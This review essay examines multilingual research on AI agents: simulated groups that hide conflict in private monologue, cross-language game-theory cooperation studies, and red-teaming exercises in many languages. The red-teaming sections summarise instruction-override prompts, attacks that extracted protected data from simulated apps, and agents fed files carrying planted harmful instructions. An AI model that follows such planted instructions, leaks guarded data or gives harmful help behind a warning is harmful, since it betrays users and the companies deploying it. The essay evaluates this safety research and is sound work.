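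But DI would rise even if agents simply obeyed. Suppose an instruction raises protective words by one standard deviation and lowers sexual words by one, with no change in monologue. DI then rises by 2, although nothing suggests that the agents are hiding anything. In the eight languages where CPI fell, monologue decreased slightly, so the entire rise in DI came from more protective words and fewer sexual ones.

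Fukui answers this objection in a companion paper by looking at what agents wrote. In an early sample of five runs with a similar safety instruction, 67% of the monologues expressed conflict right after the same agent had complied in public. Comparable English runs with no system prompt had none. One person coded the full sample, but a second coder agreed on all 40 pairs checked. So agents with ethical rules sometimes write about ethical conflict, which isn't surprising when the facility is demanding that they break those rules, but the sample doesn't show that a higher DI means more conflict.

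GPT-4o mini's DI fell when agents had the instruction, with g of −0.97 in Japanese and −1.40 in English. Fukui says that DI doesn't work for this model because it writes almost no monologue (under 1% of messages). He also suggests that the dissociation may still exist but have no channel to appear in. If a rise in DI is evidence of dissociation and a fall may mean that the dissociation is hidden, it is hard to see what result would count against the theory.

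A newer model didn't show the effect. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) ran a similar scenario with groups of five characters with English names, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ethical principles and a self-checking procedure like the earlier ones made no significant difference to DI (p = 0.379, from 150 runs). DI depended on how the group was organized and was highest when one agent secretly coordinated the others.

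In the same paper, Fukui had teams with the same types of organization review a software specification containing three planted errors. Every team found at least one. Fukui takes this as a sign that tests of output miss internal problems, but it could equally mean that DI is a weak indicator of how well a group works.

One result from the Claude experiment does fit the account of Japanese harmony. Agents given the ethical instruction referred to the other characters as individuals much less often in their private reflections (d = −1.27, an effect size on nearly the same scale as g). A safety instruction may make agents pay less attention to particular people, even in a newer model. This could harm group work, whether or not the agents are dissociating.

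### Telling agents to use names

If appeals to harmony were the problem, making agents speak to individuals should help. In the third study, Fukui added an instruction to address people by name and focus on what each person needed, a technique borrowed from group therapy. He tested it on whole groups in one set of 120 runs, and on two agents in each group of ten in another set of 60. Half the runs in each set left out the instruction for comparison.

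With a Japanese version of the added instruction, the Japanese agents did use names more, and the number of group-oriented words per reference to an individual fell from 310 to 43. But 86% of their protective messages still contained appeals to harmony, and some just added a name, as in "Yuki-san, let's all protect each other together". Fukui compares this to offenders who learn the vocabulary of a treatment program without changing their attitudes.

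He concludes that the correction made the problem worse, but the evidence from CPI is weak. The Japanese average rose from −0.12 with the standard safety instruction to +0.43 with the added one, but the interval around the effect runs from −0.41 to +1.16, so the effect could easily be zero. DI reached +1.12, its highest value in any condition. That isn't clear evidence of harm either, because an instruction about how to express concern would probably produce more protective words, which raise DI.

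One result pointed the other way. When the facility tried to impose silence at turn 14, refusals rose from 38% to 63%.

In the groups where only two agents received the added instruction, those two had an average CPI of +1.74, compared with +0.14 for the other eight (p = 0.054). The paper's description of this as roughly 13 times higher isn't meaningful, because a CPI of zero means average, not none.

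It is also unclear what the other eight agents were told. According to the main text, they had the standard safety instruction, but according to the supplement, they had none. If they did have it, a comparison with groups where only two agents had any safety instruction can't isolate the effect of using names. The English results are also hard to interpret because the supplement gives identical averages for the English and Japanese versions of the added instruction.

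### Do national culture scores explain the pattern?

Fukui chose his 16 languages using the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on dimensions such as individualism. He gave each language the score of one country, using the United States for English and Brazil for Portuguese.

Countries' individualism scores didn't predict the languages in which the instruction would fail. CPI rose in Dutch, Italian and French, whose countries score 71 to 80, and also in Chinese and Korean, whose countries score 18 to 20. Fukui recognizes that this is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on differences between individualist and collectivist cultures.

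He found a possible link with another of Hofstede's dimensions, power distance, which measures how far people with less power accept that others have more. Languages from countries with high power distance tended to have larger rises in DI. The correlation was 0.474, but its 95% interval includes zero (−0.03 to 0.79, p = 0.064).

The paper counts this prediction as supported because the correlation exceeded a preregistered threshold of 0.3. However, Fukui set that threshold after seeing a correlation of 0.56 in the first set of runs, which the final analysis also included. He describes the finding as a source of hypotheses and suggests that agents may defer to the safety instruction as they would to an authority and suppress the resulting conflict. But if agents in some languages followed the instruction more closely, their DI would rise more even without any hidden conflict.

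The paper is also inconsistent about which languages had the largest increases in DI. In the main text, Thai has the largest increase (+2.39) and Chinese one of the smallest (+0.32). In the supplement, Chinese has the largest increase (+1.38) and Thai almost none (+0.03). Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the correlation deserves little weight.

A single national score would be a crude measure in any case, because Algerian and Saudi ratings differed in Eriksson and colleagues' survey.

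### An English instruction in a Japanese conversation

The Japanese agents read a safety instruction in English and then spoke Japanese, while the English agents used English throughout. Fukui says he kept the instruction in English because companies usually do this and because translating it could have changed its meaning. The design is realistic, but it can't separate the effect of speaking Japanese from the effect of applying an English instruction to a Japanese conversation.

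He acknowledges that this mismatch is a simpler explanation than his own. A model might treat English principles as less relevant when everything else is in Japanese, or reason about them differently. The Japanese instruction to use names doesn't show which explanation is right, because it added a new demand and left the main safety instruction in English.

The results in other languages suggest that a mismatch alone doesn't cause a backfire. Fifteen of the 16 languages had a mismatch, and CPI fell in seven of those 15. In Spanish, it fell as much as in English. A mismatch might still weaken the instruction, perhaps more in some languages than in others.

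Li and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in moral dilemmas by changing the language of the story and the language of the reasoning separately. The same approach would work here:

| | Conversation in English | Conversation in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English | CPI fell | CPI rose in Llama |
| Instruction in Japanese | Not tested | Not tested |

If a Japanese instruction lowered CPI in Japanese conversations as much as an English instruction lowers it in English conversations, the language mismatch would be the likely cause, and a developer could fix the problem by translating the system prompt. If CPI still rose, something about the Japanese conversation itself would be the better explanation. With 15 runs per group, filling in the bottom row would take 30 runs, plus 15 in each language with no instruction for comparison.

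In a companion paper, Fukui favors an explanation based on Japanese conversation. The paper describes 262 earlier runs with groups of four characters. In some of them, the experimenter secretly deleted one character's messages on sexual topics. Under this censorship, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a high CPI in Japanese (+2.23), but in English its CPI was below average and its DI was above average (+0.74).

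Fukui relates this to the Japanese expectation that people "read the air" by inferring what others leave unsaid and adjusting to the group's mood. A cautious, indirect agent sounds normal in Japanese, so the others don't ask why it avoids a subject. In English, the same caution sounds evasive, and he thinks the resulting friction turns the conflict inward. This is plausible for Japanese, but it doesn't explain why CPI also rose in Dutch and French when he later tested 16 languages.

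In his earlier runs, Fukui also directly tested a safety instruction on Llama 3.3 70B, with principles and self-checking like those in the later study. The instruction had no clear effect on CPI (g = −0.14, interval −0.58 to 0.29), but that figure combines English and Japanese, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. DI rose in both languages. Fukui concedes that these data can't distinguish his account from one in which models have simply had more safety training in English.

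*Not Just RLHF*, by Kumarappan and Mujoo, also provides evidence against his broader view that groups of models misbehave because the models have been made safe. Models in multi-agent systems abandoned correct answers 44% to 98% of the time, depending on the strength of the opposing consensus and how the system presented it. Base models, which had not yet been through instruction training, showed the same pattern, and alignment training partly reduced it, so in these experiments the tendency to give in to a group came from pretraining.

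Kumarappan and Mujoo studied training instead of a safety instruction and didn't compare languages, so their result doesn't directly contradict the Japanese one, but it suggests another possible cause. If models learn from ordinary text to go along with a group, they may learn this to different degrees from Japanese and English text, regardless of any later safety instruction.

Fukui has published the conversation logs, so other researchers could check his claims without running new simulations. Native speakers could read the turns about forced intimacy and expulsion, without being told which groups had the instruction, and record whether anyone defended the person under threat and whether the group went ahead. If instructed Japanese groups went ahead more often than uninstructed ones, that would be much stronger evidence of a backfire than a rise in bracketed thoughts.

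## Do models cooperate differently when they play each other in another language?

Fukui had to judge his simulated groups by counting words, because a conversation has no agreed score. In a game with fixed payoffs, each player picks one of a few moves, and the rules assign a score to every combination of moves. The scores are the same in English and Vietnamese, so if a model plays differently in the two languages, the cause must be the wording of the prompt or the way the model handles the language.

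### Three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can either protect the other (cooperate) or betray the other (defect). Players try to keep their penalties low. With the penalties that most of the research below uses, three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 and 2 |
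| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 and 10 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 6 and 6 |

Player 1 ends with a total penalty of 8 and player 2 with 18. In any single round, defecting lowers a player's own penalty from 2 to 0 if the other cooperates and from 10 to 6 if the other defects. But if both had cooperated throughout, each would have ended with only 6, so defecting left even player 1 worse off. When both players know which round is the last, standard theory predicts that selfish players will defect every time. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before it can't secure cooperation later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

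Much of the multilingual research on this game uses software that Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues introduced in *FAIRGAME* (2025). In each round, the software inserts the penalties and the moves so far into a template in the chosen language, then asks the model to choose Option A (defect) or Option B (cooperate).

### Five languages and ten sizes of penalty

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Five commercial models each played ten-round games against a copy of themselves in five languages. The researchers also multiplied all the penalties by the same constant, which doesn't change which move is best. They tested ten constants, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 40 pairs for each combination of model, language and constant, or 10,000 pairs in total.

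The prompts described half the players as cooperative and half as selfish, so the results don't show how the models play without a persona. The table, calculated from the paper's results, gives the average percentage of cooperative moves. The number in parentheses is the gap in percentage points between the scales with the most and the least cooperation.

| | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
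|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 (14) | 43 (31) | 24 (13) | 57 (25) | 42 (25) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 (45) | 66 (23) | 57 (29) | 55 (41) | 46 (36) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71 (41) | 73 (32) | 76 (31) | 71 (16) | 84 (24) |
| Qwen3 235B | 46 (16) | 37 (8) | 47 (15) | 46 (8) | 42 (12) |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 (86) | 80 (54) | 84 (74) | 60 (38) | 59 (79) |

The effect of language on cooperation depends on the model. Claude cooperated much less in Vietnamese than in English, while Grok cooperated more. Averaged over the five models, cooperation ranged only from 55% in Arabic to 62% in English. Language alone accounts for 1.5% of the variation in the results, and the particular pairing of model and language accounts for another 17%.

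Every model's cooperation rate also changed with the size of the penalties, which should have made no difference. In English, Grok cooperated 14% of the time with the smallest penalties and almost always with penalties ten times the usual size. For four of the five models, the gap in cooperation between penalty sizes was widest in English.

Changing the size of the penalties can reverse which language a model cooperates in more. With penalties a hundredth of the usual size, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 75% of the time in French and 45% in English. With the usual penalties, it cooperated 55% of the time in French and 86% in English. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, so two studies using different penalty sizes could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model cooperates more in French or English.

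Much of the effect appears before the players have interacted. In four of the five models, cooperation varied more between scales in the first round, when a player has seen only its prompt, than in later rounds, though the first-round figures rest on fewer decisions, which inflates this variation somewhat. In later rounds, a player's own last move predicted its next one better than its partner's last move did, though only slightly for Claude. These differences therefore seem to come mostly from how each model interprets its prompt, and less from how the players interact.

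Scoring could also contribute, because the software recorded a defection if it couldn't interpret a reply after three attempts. A model that answered unclearly in one language would therefore seem less cooperative in that language. The software never recorded a defection for this reason with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the only model for which the researchers kept full records.

### Penalties to maximize

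The Arabic and Chinese results have a more serious problem. The templates in those languages list penalties, as the others do, but then tell the player to maximize its reward. Han and colleagues took the templates from FAIRGAME and knowingly kept this fault so that their experiment would match the published one. Because of the fault, they treat the five languages as five different prompts and decline to attribute the differences to culture.

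The fault can reverse the meaning of the moves. Suppose a player takes the numbers as rewards:

| Other player's move | Number for choosing A | Number for choosing B | Better if penalties | Better if rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | A | B |
| B | 0 | 2 | A | B |

Two players who both choose A would now get 6 each, and two who both choose B would get 2 each. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but B is now the selfish move, and the software still counts B as cooperation. A selfish player that took the Chinese goal sentence literally would therefore choose B and look generous. Claude's 57% cooperation rate in Chinese, its highest in any language, could reflect generosity, selfishness or confusion.

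The contradiction is the same at every scale, so it doesn't undermine the finding that Arabic and Chinese players responded to the size of the penalties. But it weakens any claim that they responded more or less strongly than English players did, because a model might resolve the contradiction differently when the numbers are small.

The English, French and Vietnamese templates don't have this fault, so it can't explain Claude's low cooperation in Vietnamese or GPT's reversal between English and French. Other differences in wording might explain these results.

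### What happens to the earlier findings

The original FAIRGAME study tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same five languages. Penalties were generally lower in English, meaning the models cooperated more. Penalties were high in Chinese and Vietnamese, particularly for Mistral Large. Buscemi and colleagues suggested that linguistic or cultural differences might make the game harder for models to interpret in French and Arabic.

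If the study used its published templates, which seems likely, the Arabic and Chinese figures can't support any conclusion about language or culture, though the comparisons among English, French and Vietnamese still can. The study also scored each model's inconsistency across all five languages. That score needs recalculating without the two faulty templates, because a model could do badly on it just by reacting to a contradictory instruction.

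FAIRGAME's second game, the Battle of the Sexes, is probably less affected, because its numbers are rewards and an instruction to maximize them would be correct. The players prefer different outcomes, but both do better if they choose the same one. All four models cooperated most in French.

Native speakers had edited every FAIRGAME translation by hand. A sentence about maximizing a reward reads naturally in Chinese, so a reviewer would notice the mistake only by comparing the sentence with the penalties.

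Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, drew a much stronger conclusion from prisoner's dilemma games in the same five languages. They used a classifier to match each player's moves to textbook strategies, such as always defecting, and attributed the differences between languages to "Linguistic-Cultural Priming". But the paper gives two incompatible accounts of those differences, and a cultural explanation that can fit both is not much use. In the main text, players defect unconditionally most often in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. In the appendix, they defect unconditionally most often in English, supposedly because of individualism in English text, and cooperate unconditionally most often in Vietnamese, supposedly because of collectivist norms.

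The paper also treats the same numbers as both rewards and penalties. It calls 10 the payoff for betraying a cooperator and 6 the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is correct only if the numbers are rewards, but then counts Option A as defection, which is correct only if they are penalties. Han and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later declined to infer a cultural cause, and that position is better supported.

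### Sharing a pot in English and Vietnamese

Huynh and colleagues also tested groups of three in a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, a player either contributes 10 to a common pot or keeps it. The rules multiply the pot and divide it equally:

payoff = multiplier × total contributions / 3 − own contribution

With a multiplier of 2, each player gains 10 if all three contribute (2 × 30 / 3 − 10). If one keeps the money, that player gains 13.3 and the other two gain 3.3 each. If nobody contributes, nobody gains. The study used multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, all low enough that a player always gains more in a given round by keeping the money.

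Players started out contributing roughly 40% to 60% of the time in both languages. Contributions then fell faster and ended lower in Vietnamese than in English. Among players described as cooperative, the gap between the languages reached 29 percentage points. According to the conclusion, all the models contributed substantially more in English, but in the detailed results Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both languages. GPT-4o had the largest gap, but its round-by-round results average only six runs instead of the planned ten.

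The English public goods template describes payoffs as gains and tells the player to maximize them, so it doesn't have the prisoner's dilemma fault. The paper doesn't print the Vietnamese template, so readers can't check that it matches the English one. FAIRGAME's Vietnamese prisoner's dilemma template has the correct goal, but the public goods templates were new, so this doesn't show that the Vietnamese one is also correct.

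Huynh and colleagues suggest that English prompts may evoke fairness more strongly, and that models may react more pessimistically in Vietnamese when someone keeps the money. They didn't test either idea. Models are unlikely to be generally less cooperative in Vietnamese, since Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok cooperated more in Vietnamese than in English in the later prisoner's dilemma games.

### Bargaining in Indian languages

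In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of different models play three bargaining games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, for a total of 4,320 games. In the first, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. In the second game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. In the third, players exchange two kinds of resource.

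| | English | Hindi | Punjabi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum: offers accepted (%) | 93.1 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 84.4 |
| Ultimatum: average first offer | 43.3 | 45.1 | 38.0 | 43.2 |
| Sale: agreement reached (%) | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| Exchange: average units traded | 16.1 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.8 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that Indian languages make bargaining less stable when players compete over a fixed amount. This fits the ultimatum game, where players accepted significantly fewer offers in Gujarati and Punjabi, but not the sale, where they reached agreement slightly more often in all three Indian languages than in English.

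They also associate these languages with richer exploration in the exchange game, because players traded more. But the two players' final holdings added up to 60 on average in every language, so the extra trading created no extra value by the study's own measure.

The English games aren't a perfect baseline, because the games in other languages added a line to the English system prompt. It told the player to speak and bargain only in, say, Punjabi, and to negotiate accordingly. A model might take that as a cue to play a stereotyped Punjabi trader. The main ultimatum game results held when Sinha and colleagues reworded the line in two ways and when they wrote it in the target language. The results are therefore less likely to depend on the exact wording, but the models could still have been role-playing.

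### Messages between players

Exchanging messages doesn't reliably help models cooperate, and its effect depends on the language. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), the FAIRGAME researchers let players exchange a message before each move. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in Arabic and in most English games. They made it less cooperative in Vietnamese, though it still cooperated more in Vietnamese than in the other two languages. Messages made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages.

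In the Battle of the Sexes, Llama showed roughly the reverse pattern. Messages helped or made no difference in Vietnamese, while players in English and Arabic often did slightly better without them. This game's results were unstable, so they are weak evidence about any one language. If the Arabic prisoner's dilemma template still had the faulty goal sentence, some players in Arabic may also have persuaded each other to choose the wrong move.

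In all of these studies, both players in a game used the same language. A Vietnamese customer's agent and an American company's agent might negotiate in different languages. FAIRGAME selects each player's template separately, so it could run such pairs without much change.

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show why an experiment pairing players in different languages would be worth doing. Suppose one copy plays in English and cooperates 41% of the time, while the other plays in Vietnamese and cooperates 24% of the time. If neither reacts to the other, the English player can expect a total penalty of about 60 over ten rounds and the Vietnamese player about 43, a difference due entirely to the language of their prompts. Real players do react to each other, so the actual gap could be smaller or larger.

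### Is cooperation a sign of safety tuning?

Current evidence only weakly links differences in cooperation across languages to safety tuning, because these games contain no harmful request for a model to refuse. FAIRGAME prompts players to lower their own penalties or raise their own payoffs, so a model that defects may just be following instructions. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating also means protecting a fellow suspect from the police, which a well-behaved model might reasonably refuse.

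The persona results make cooperation rates even harder to interpret. Qwen3 cooperated 7% of the time when its prompt described it as cooperative and 80% of the time when described as selfish. Han and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the story doesn't make clear whether "cooperate" means with the other suspect or with the police. Qwen3 would also show this reversal if it mistook the penalties for rewards. In either case, its average cooperation rate doesn't measure how considerate it is.

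Models may also be recalling the textbook prisoner's dilemma. Buscemi and colleagues rewrote the game as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together. Cooperation stayed about as high as before, and when asked, the models recognized the story as a prisoner's dilemma.

In the public goods game, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes contributed even when its prompt called it selfish, which Huynh and colleagues see as an effect of alignment training. But it did so only about 2% of the time, compared with about 1% for Mistral Large and 0% for GPT-4o. Differences this small could easily have another cause.

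Han and colleagues propose a better test, comparing the base version of an open model with its tuned version. To find out whether tuning carries over between languages, researchers would need to run both versions in at least two languages, with matching templates and a check that the model can identify which move lowers its penalty. If tuning raised cooperation in English but not in Vietnamese, that would be evidence of poor transfer. But if the base version already showed the same gap between the languages, the cause would more likely be pretraining or the prompts.

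## What has multilingual red-teaming shown about the gaps in coverage?

A company that wants to offer an assistant in Thai needs to know how often the model refuses harmful requests in Thai, how it handles insults that only Thais would recognize, and what it does once it can open customers' files. Results for one language, kind of harm or setting often don't hold for another, so it helps to picture test coverage as a grid with those three dimensions. Ten languages, five kinds of harm and three settings make 150 cells, and each cell needs many answers from the model.

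Between late 2024 and early 2026, five organized exercises filled some of the cells outside English, with help from people who speak the languages. The table shows which cells they filled. Governments ran the first four, and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism, ran the last.

| Kind of harm | Setting | Languages other than English |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, privacy, intellectual property, overridden instructions | Chat | Cantonese (in part), French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Persian, Swahili, Telugu |
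| Cultural bias | Chat | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Tamil (online only), Thai, Vietnamese |
| Fraud, leaks of sensitive information | Agents with tools | French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Persian, Swahili, Telugu |
| Leaks of protected data | Simulated apps | Burmese, Filipino, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Khmer, Korean, Lao, Malay, Mandarin, Thai, Vietnamese |
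| Antisemitism | Chat | Persian |

Together the exercises cover 18 languages besides English, but only Japanese, Korean and Mandarin appear in all four government exercises. Swahili is the only African language among them. Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese are missing, though academic test sets such as MultiJail include Arabic. None of the exercises set out to test long conversations, in which Marx and Dunaiski found newer models still often gave harmful answers in African languages.

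### Ten languages and two models

The first row comes from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, which reports the second of three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. According to Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, the first exercise tested Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge, so it measured ability rather than safety.

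For the second exercise, the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two open models from 2024, with up to 699 prompts per language. Human annotators judged an answer acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Acceptance rates were generally slightly lower in other languages than in English, and all were within about 10% to 15% of the English rate.

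Results for some combinations of language and harm were much weaker than these averages. When prompts tried to override the models' instructions, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. In Swahili, the two models' rates of acceptable answers differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm. The network didn't reveal which model was which, so a Kenyan company choosing between them can't use that result.

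On privacy, the best of the other languages beat English by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The top score among several languages is usually partly luck, and with at most 148 privacy prompts per language, the 8-point difference means little. But the English answers did often open with a warning and then supply the information anyway. The models sometimes did much the same in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, and the judge model often accepted such answers because of the warning.

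In Cantonese, the exercise covered only intellectual property and part of the privacy category. A native speaker edited the prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong, but the annotators judged the answers as if the users were Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some of the requests were no longer harmful under Canadian law. The models failed only in Cantonese about as often as they failed only in English. This result is encouraging for Cantonese speakers in Canada, but it doesn't cover crime and may not apply to users in Hong Kong.

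The institutes produced practical advice, such as adapting prompts to each culture and repeating every test, but they have not yet turned it into a common standard for red-teaming. Their guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), mostly covers tests of ability. It excludes red-teaming, refusal tests and tests of agents, though the network may cover them later.

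### Bias that a translated test would miss

The network's prompts were mostly translations, which suit harms that people recognize almost everywhere, such as violent crime. For its report *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) looked for harms that depend on local knowledge. In November 2024, it brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to test Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 and SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia.

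The experts posed as ordinary users and tried to draw out stereotypes, once in English and once in a language of their own country. In one English example, a participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. These choices repeat racial stereotypes that are familiar in Singapore but that a reader elsewhere might not notice.

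Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had built this distinction into its Aya red-teaming dataset earlier in 2024. Speakers of eight languages (English, Arabic, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish) wrote harmful prompts and labelled each one as global or local. People anywhere would recognize a global harm, while understanding a local harm takes knowledge of a particular culture or history. The labels let testers check whether a model that refuses to write a bomb threat in Hindi also refuses to write an insult about caste.

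The prison dialogue shows that local harms can occur without a local language. A developer could test Malay thoroughly with translated prompts and still miss harms that arise when Singaporeans write in English. The grid therefore needs separate entries for language and place.

The participants in Singapore flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and annotators confirmed 1,335 of them. The table shows the share they confirmed.

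| Kind of bias | English (%) | Regional languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| Geography or nationality | 48.9 | 64.8 |
| Wealth and class | 46.2 | 66.2 |
| Gender | 47.2 | 69.6 |
| "Unique challenges" | 44.3 | 77.3 |
| All | 49.2 | 67.2 |

IMDA interprets the higher shares as a sign that protections may be weaker outside English. That may be true, but the comparison has several problems. The participants used different prompts in the two halves, and some were more fluent in their own language. IMDA staff scored the English answers, while an annotator from each country scored the answers in that country's language. A Singaporean official might well overlook a stereotype about a Korean province that a Korean would notice. The gap was smallest for race and religion, which are sensitive subjects in Singapore too.

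These percentages also don't measure how common bias is in ordinary use. Suppose models give biased answers to one question in a thousand in both Thai and English. If the Thai testers flag only blatant cases and the English testers flag doubtful ones too, annotators might confirm bias in 90% of the flagged Thai answers and 50% of the flagged English ones.

The evidence supports the claim that people who look for bias can easily find it without trying to trick the model, which is narrower than IMDA's claim that bias is "not uncommon" in everyday use. Participants needed only one prompt in 86.1% of confirmed cases, but they earned more points for using fewer prompts and bonus points for covering more kinds of bias. Some of their questions forced the model to choose between two groups. IMDA suspects that models may sometimes just pick the first group mentioned, which a tester could check by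 reversing the order.

The examples are more useful than the percentages. In Thai, a participant presented an idiom as an insult to older women, when it usually describes someone clever or experienced, and the model repeated the mistake. An annotator who didn't know the idiom could easily have marked the answer as acceptable.

### Four chatbots on antisemitism in Persian

The network's tests included Persian but didn't focus on hatred of particular groups. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, ADL asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 about the war and about Jews, in English and Persian. It published the results that July in *Lost in Translation* (2026).

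According to ADL, all four models were less likely to name and reject antisemitism in Persian. One question was whether recent US behavior toward Iran had been "Jewlike", a translation of a common derogatory adjective in Persian. In English, Gemini called the term an antisemitic stereotype or refused to answer, but in Persian it mostly discussed strategy and national interests. Grok firmly rejected the claim that Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews when asked in English, but in one Persian answer it wrote only that he wasn't a puppet "in the strictest sense".

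ADL separates such differences in interpretation from differences in knowledge. For example, ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none. Some models described the war in detail in English but treated it as hypothetical in Persian. ADL doesn't know why, but the chatbots may have searched the web more often when the question was in English. If so, some of the gap would come from the search feature, and safety tuning in Persian wouldn't fix that part. Claude described the war in detail in at least one Persian answer, so it could sometimes find the information.

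The study gives no rates, so readers can't tell how often the Persian answers were worse. The number of answers is also unclear. ADL reports 800, but asking four models eight questions ten times in each of two languages would produce 640. Ten questions would produce 800, and one of the tables refers to a tenth question. In the summary, Gemini gives detailed answers in English and hypothetical ones in Persian, but the appendix shows what looks like the same contrast under Claude's name.

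Another weakness is that ADL's researchers compared the English answers with Persian answers machine-translated by a newer Gemini model. A native speaker checked a random sample of 20 answers and some of the important quotations. A translation that softened a sharp phrase could make a Persian answer look evasive, though it can't explain why links or mentions of the war were missing.

ADL also wrote its questions with a particular user in mind, one who had encountered conspiracy theories, and it acknowledges that it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. A Persian speaker might think everyone already knows the adjective is an insult, so an answer needn't point it out. That defense is weaker for Grok's answer, which didn't rule out the conspiracy theory itself.

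The answers quoted in ADL's press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), are good evidence that these chatbots sometimes handled antisemitic questions worse in Persian than in English. They are not enough to support the "systemic failures" that an ADL director describes in the release. To measure the gap, Persian speakers could mark whether each of the original Persian answers rejected the stereotype, and English speakers could do the same for the English answers.

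### Apps that are supposed to keep a secret

A model connected to a company's records can also leak information. IMDA tested this in January 2026 with more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries, who tried to extract protected data from seven simulated apps. They attacked an English version of each app and a version in a language of their country. The apps ran on either Google's Gemma 3 or a version of SEA-LION built on Gemma.

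IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attempts into four types. Attempts that exploited gaps in how the apps understood a language succeeded 58.9% of the time in regional languages and 48.2% in English. Those that exploited how models process written text succeeded 52.5% of the time in regional languages and 21.6% in English. A third type had similar success rates, 47.3% in regional languages and 46.3% in English. Social and cultural appeals succeeded less often in regional languages (26.3%) than in English (37.6%).

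A simple average of the four rates is 46% in regional languages and 38% in English. Without the attempts that exploited text processing, both averages are 44%. The results therefore point to one large weakness outside English, but are much weaker evidence that the apps were generally easier to attack in regional languages.

The regional rates are also averages over all the countries, and IMDA assigned each country only one of the two models. A difference between the Thai and Japanese results could therefore be due to a difference between Gemma and SEA-LION. Participants from Vietnam did find that an approach that worked quickly in Vietnamese didn't give similar results in other languages, such as Malay. This suggests that a developer can't assume that fixing a weakness in one language will fix it in other languages in the region.

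IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary, reports that one participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get data from an app in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. This shows the app could fail in Khmer, but it is one person's experience with one app. If the participant attacked the English version first, the practice may have helped in Khmer. IMDA also found that the same prompt could fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so luck may have played a part.

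At least some of the apps had their safety instructions in the regional language too. A leak in Khmer could mean that the model misunderstood the question or that it gave too little weight to an instruction written in Khmer. According to Fukui, companies usually keep such instructions in English, so the results may not apply to them.

### Agents that act in several languages

An agent is an AI system that plans a task and uses tools, such as email or a payment service, to carry it out. A Hindi speaker might ask an agent to publish a list of messages without noticing that one contains a password. A safe agent would leave out the password or ask what to do.

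The network included such tasks in its third joint exercise, in July 2025 (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two unnamed models handled 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file or web page that contained a harmful instruction. The rest were harmless but vague or risky requests, like the Hindi speaker's.

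| Tasks passed (%) | Lowest language | Average | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, closed model | 33 | 46 | 57 |
| Smaller, open model | 14 | 23 | 35 |

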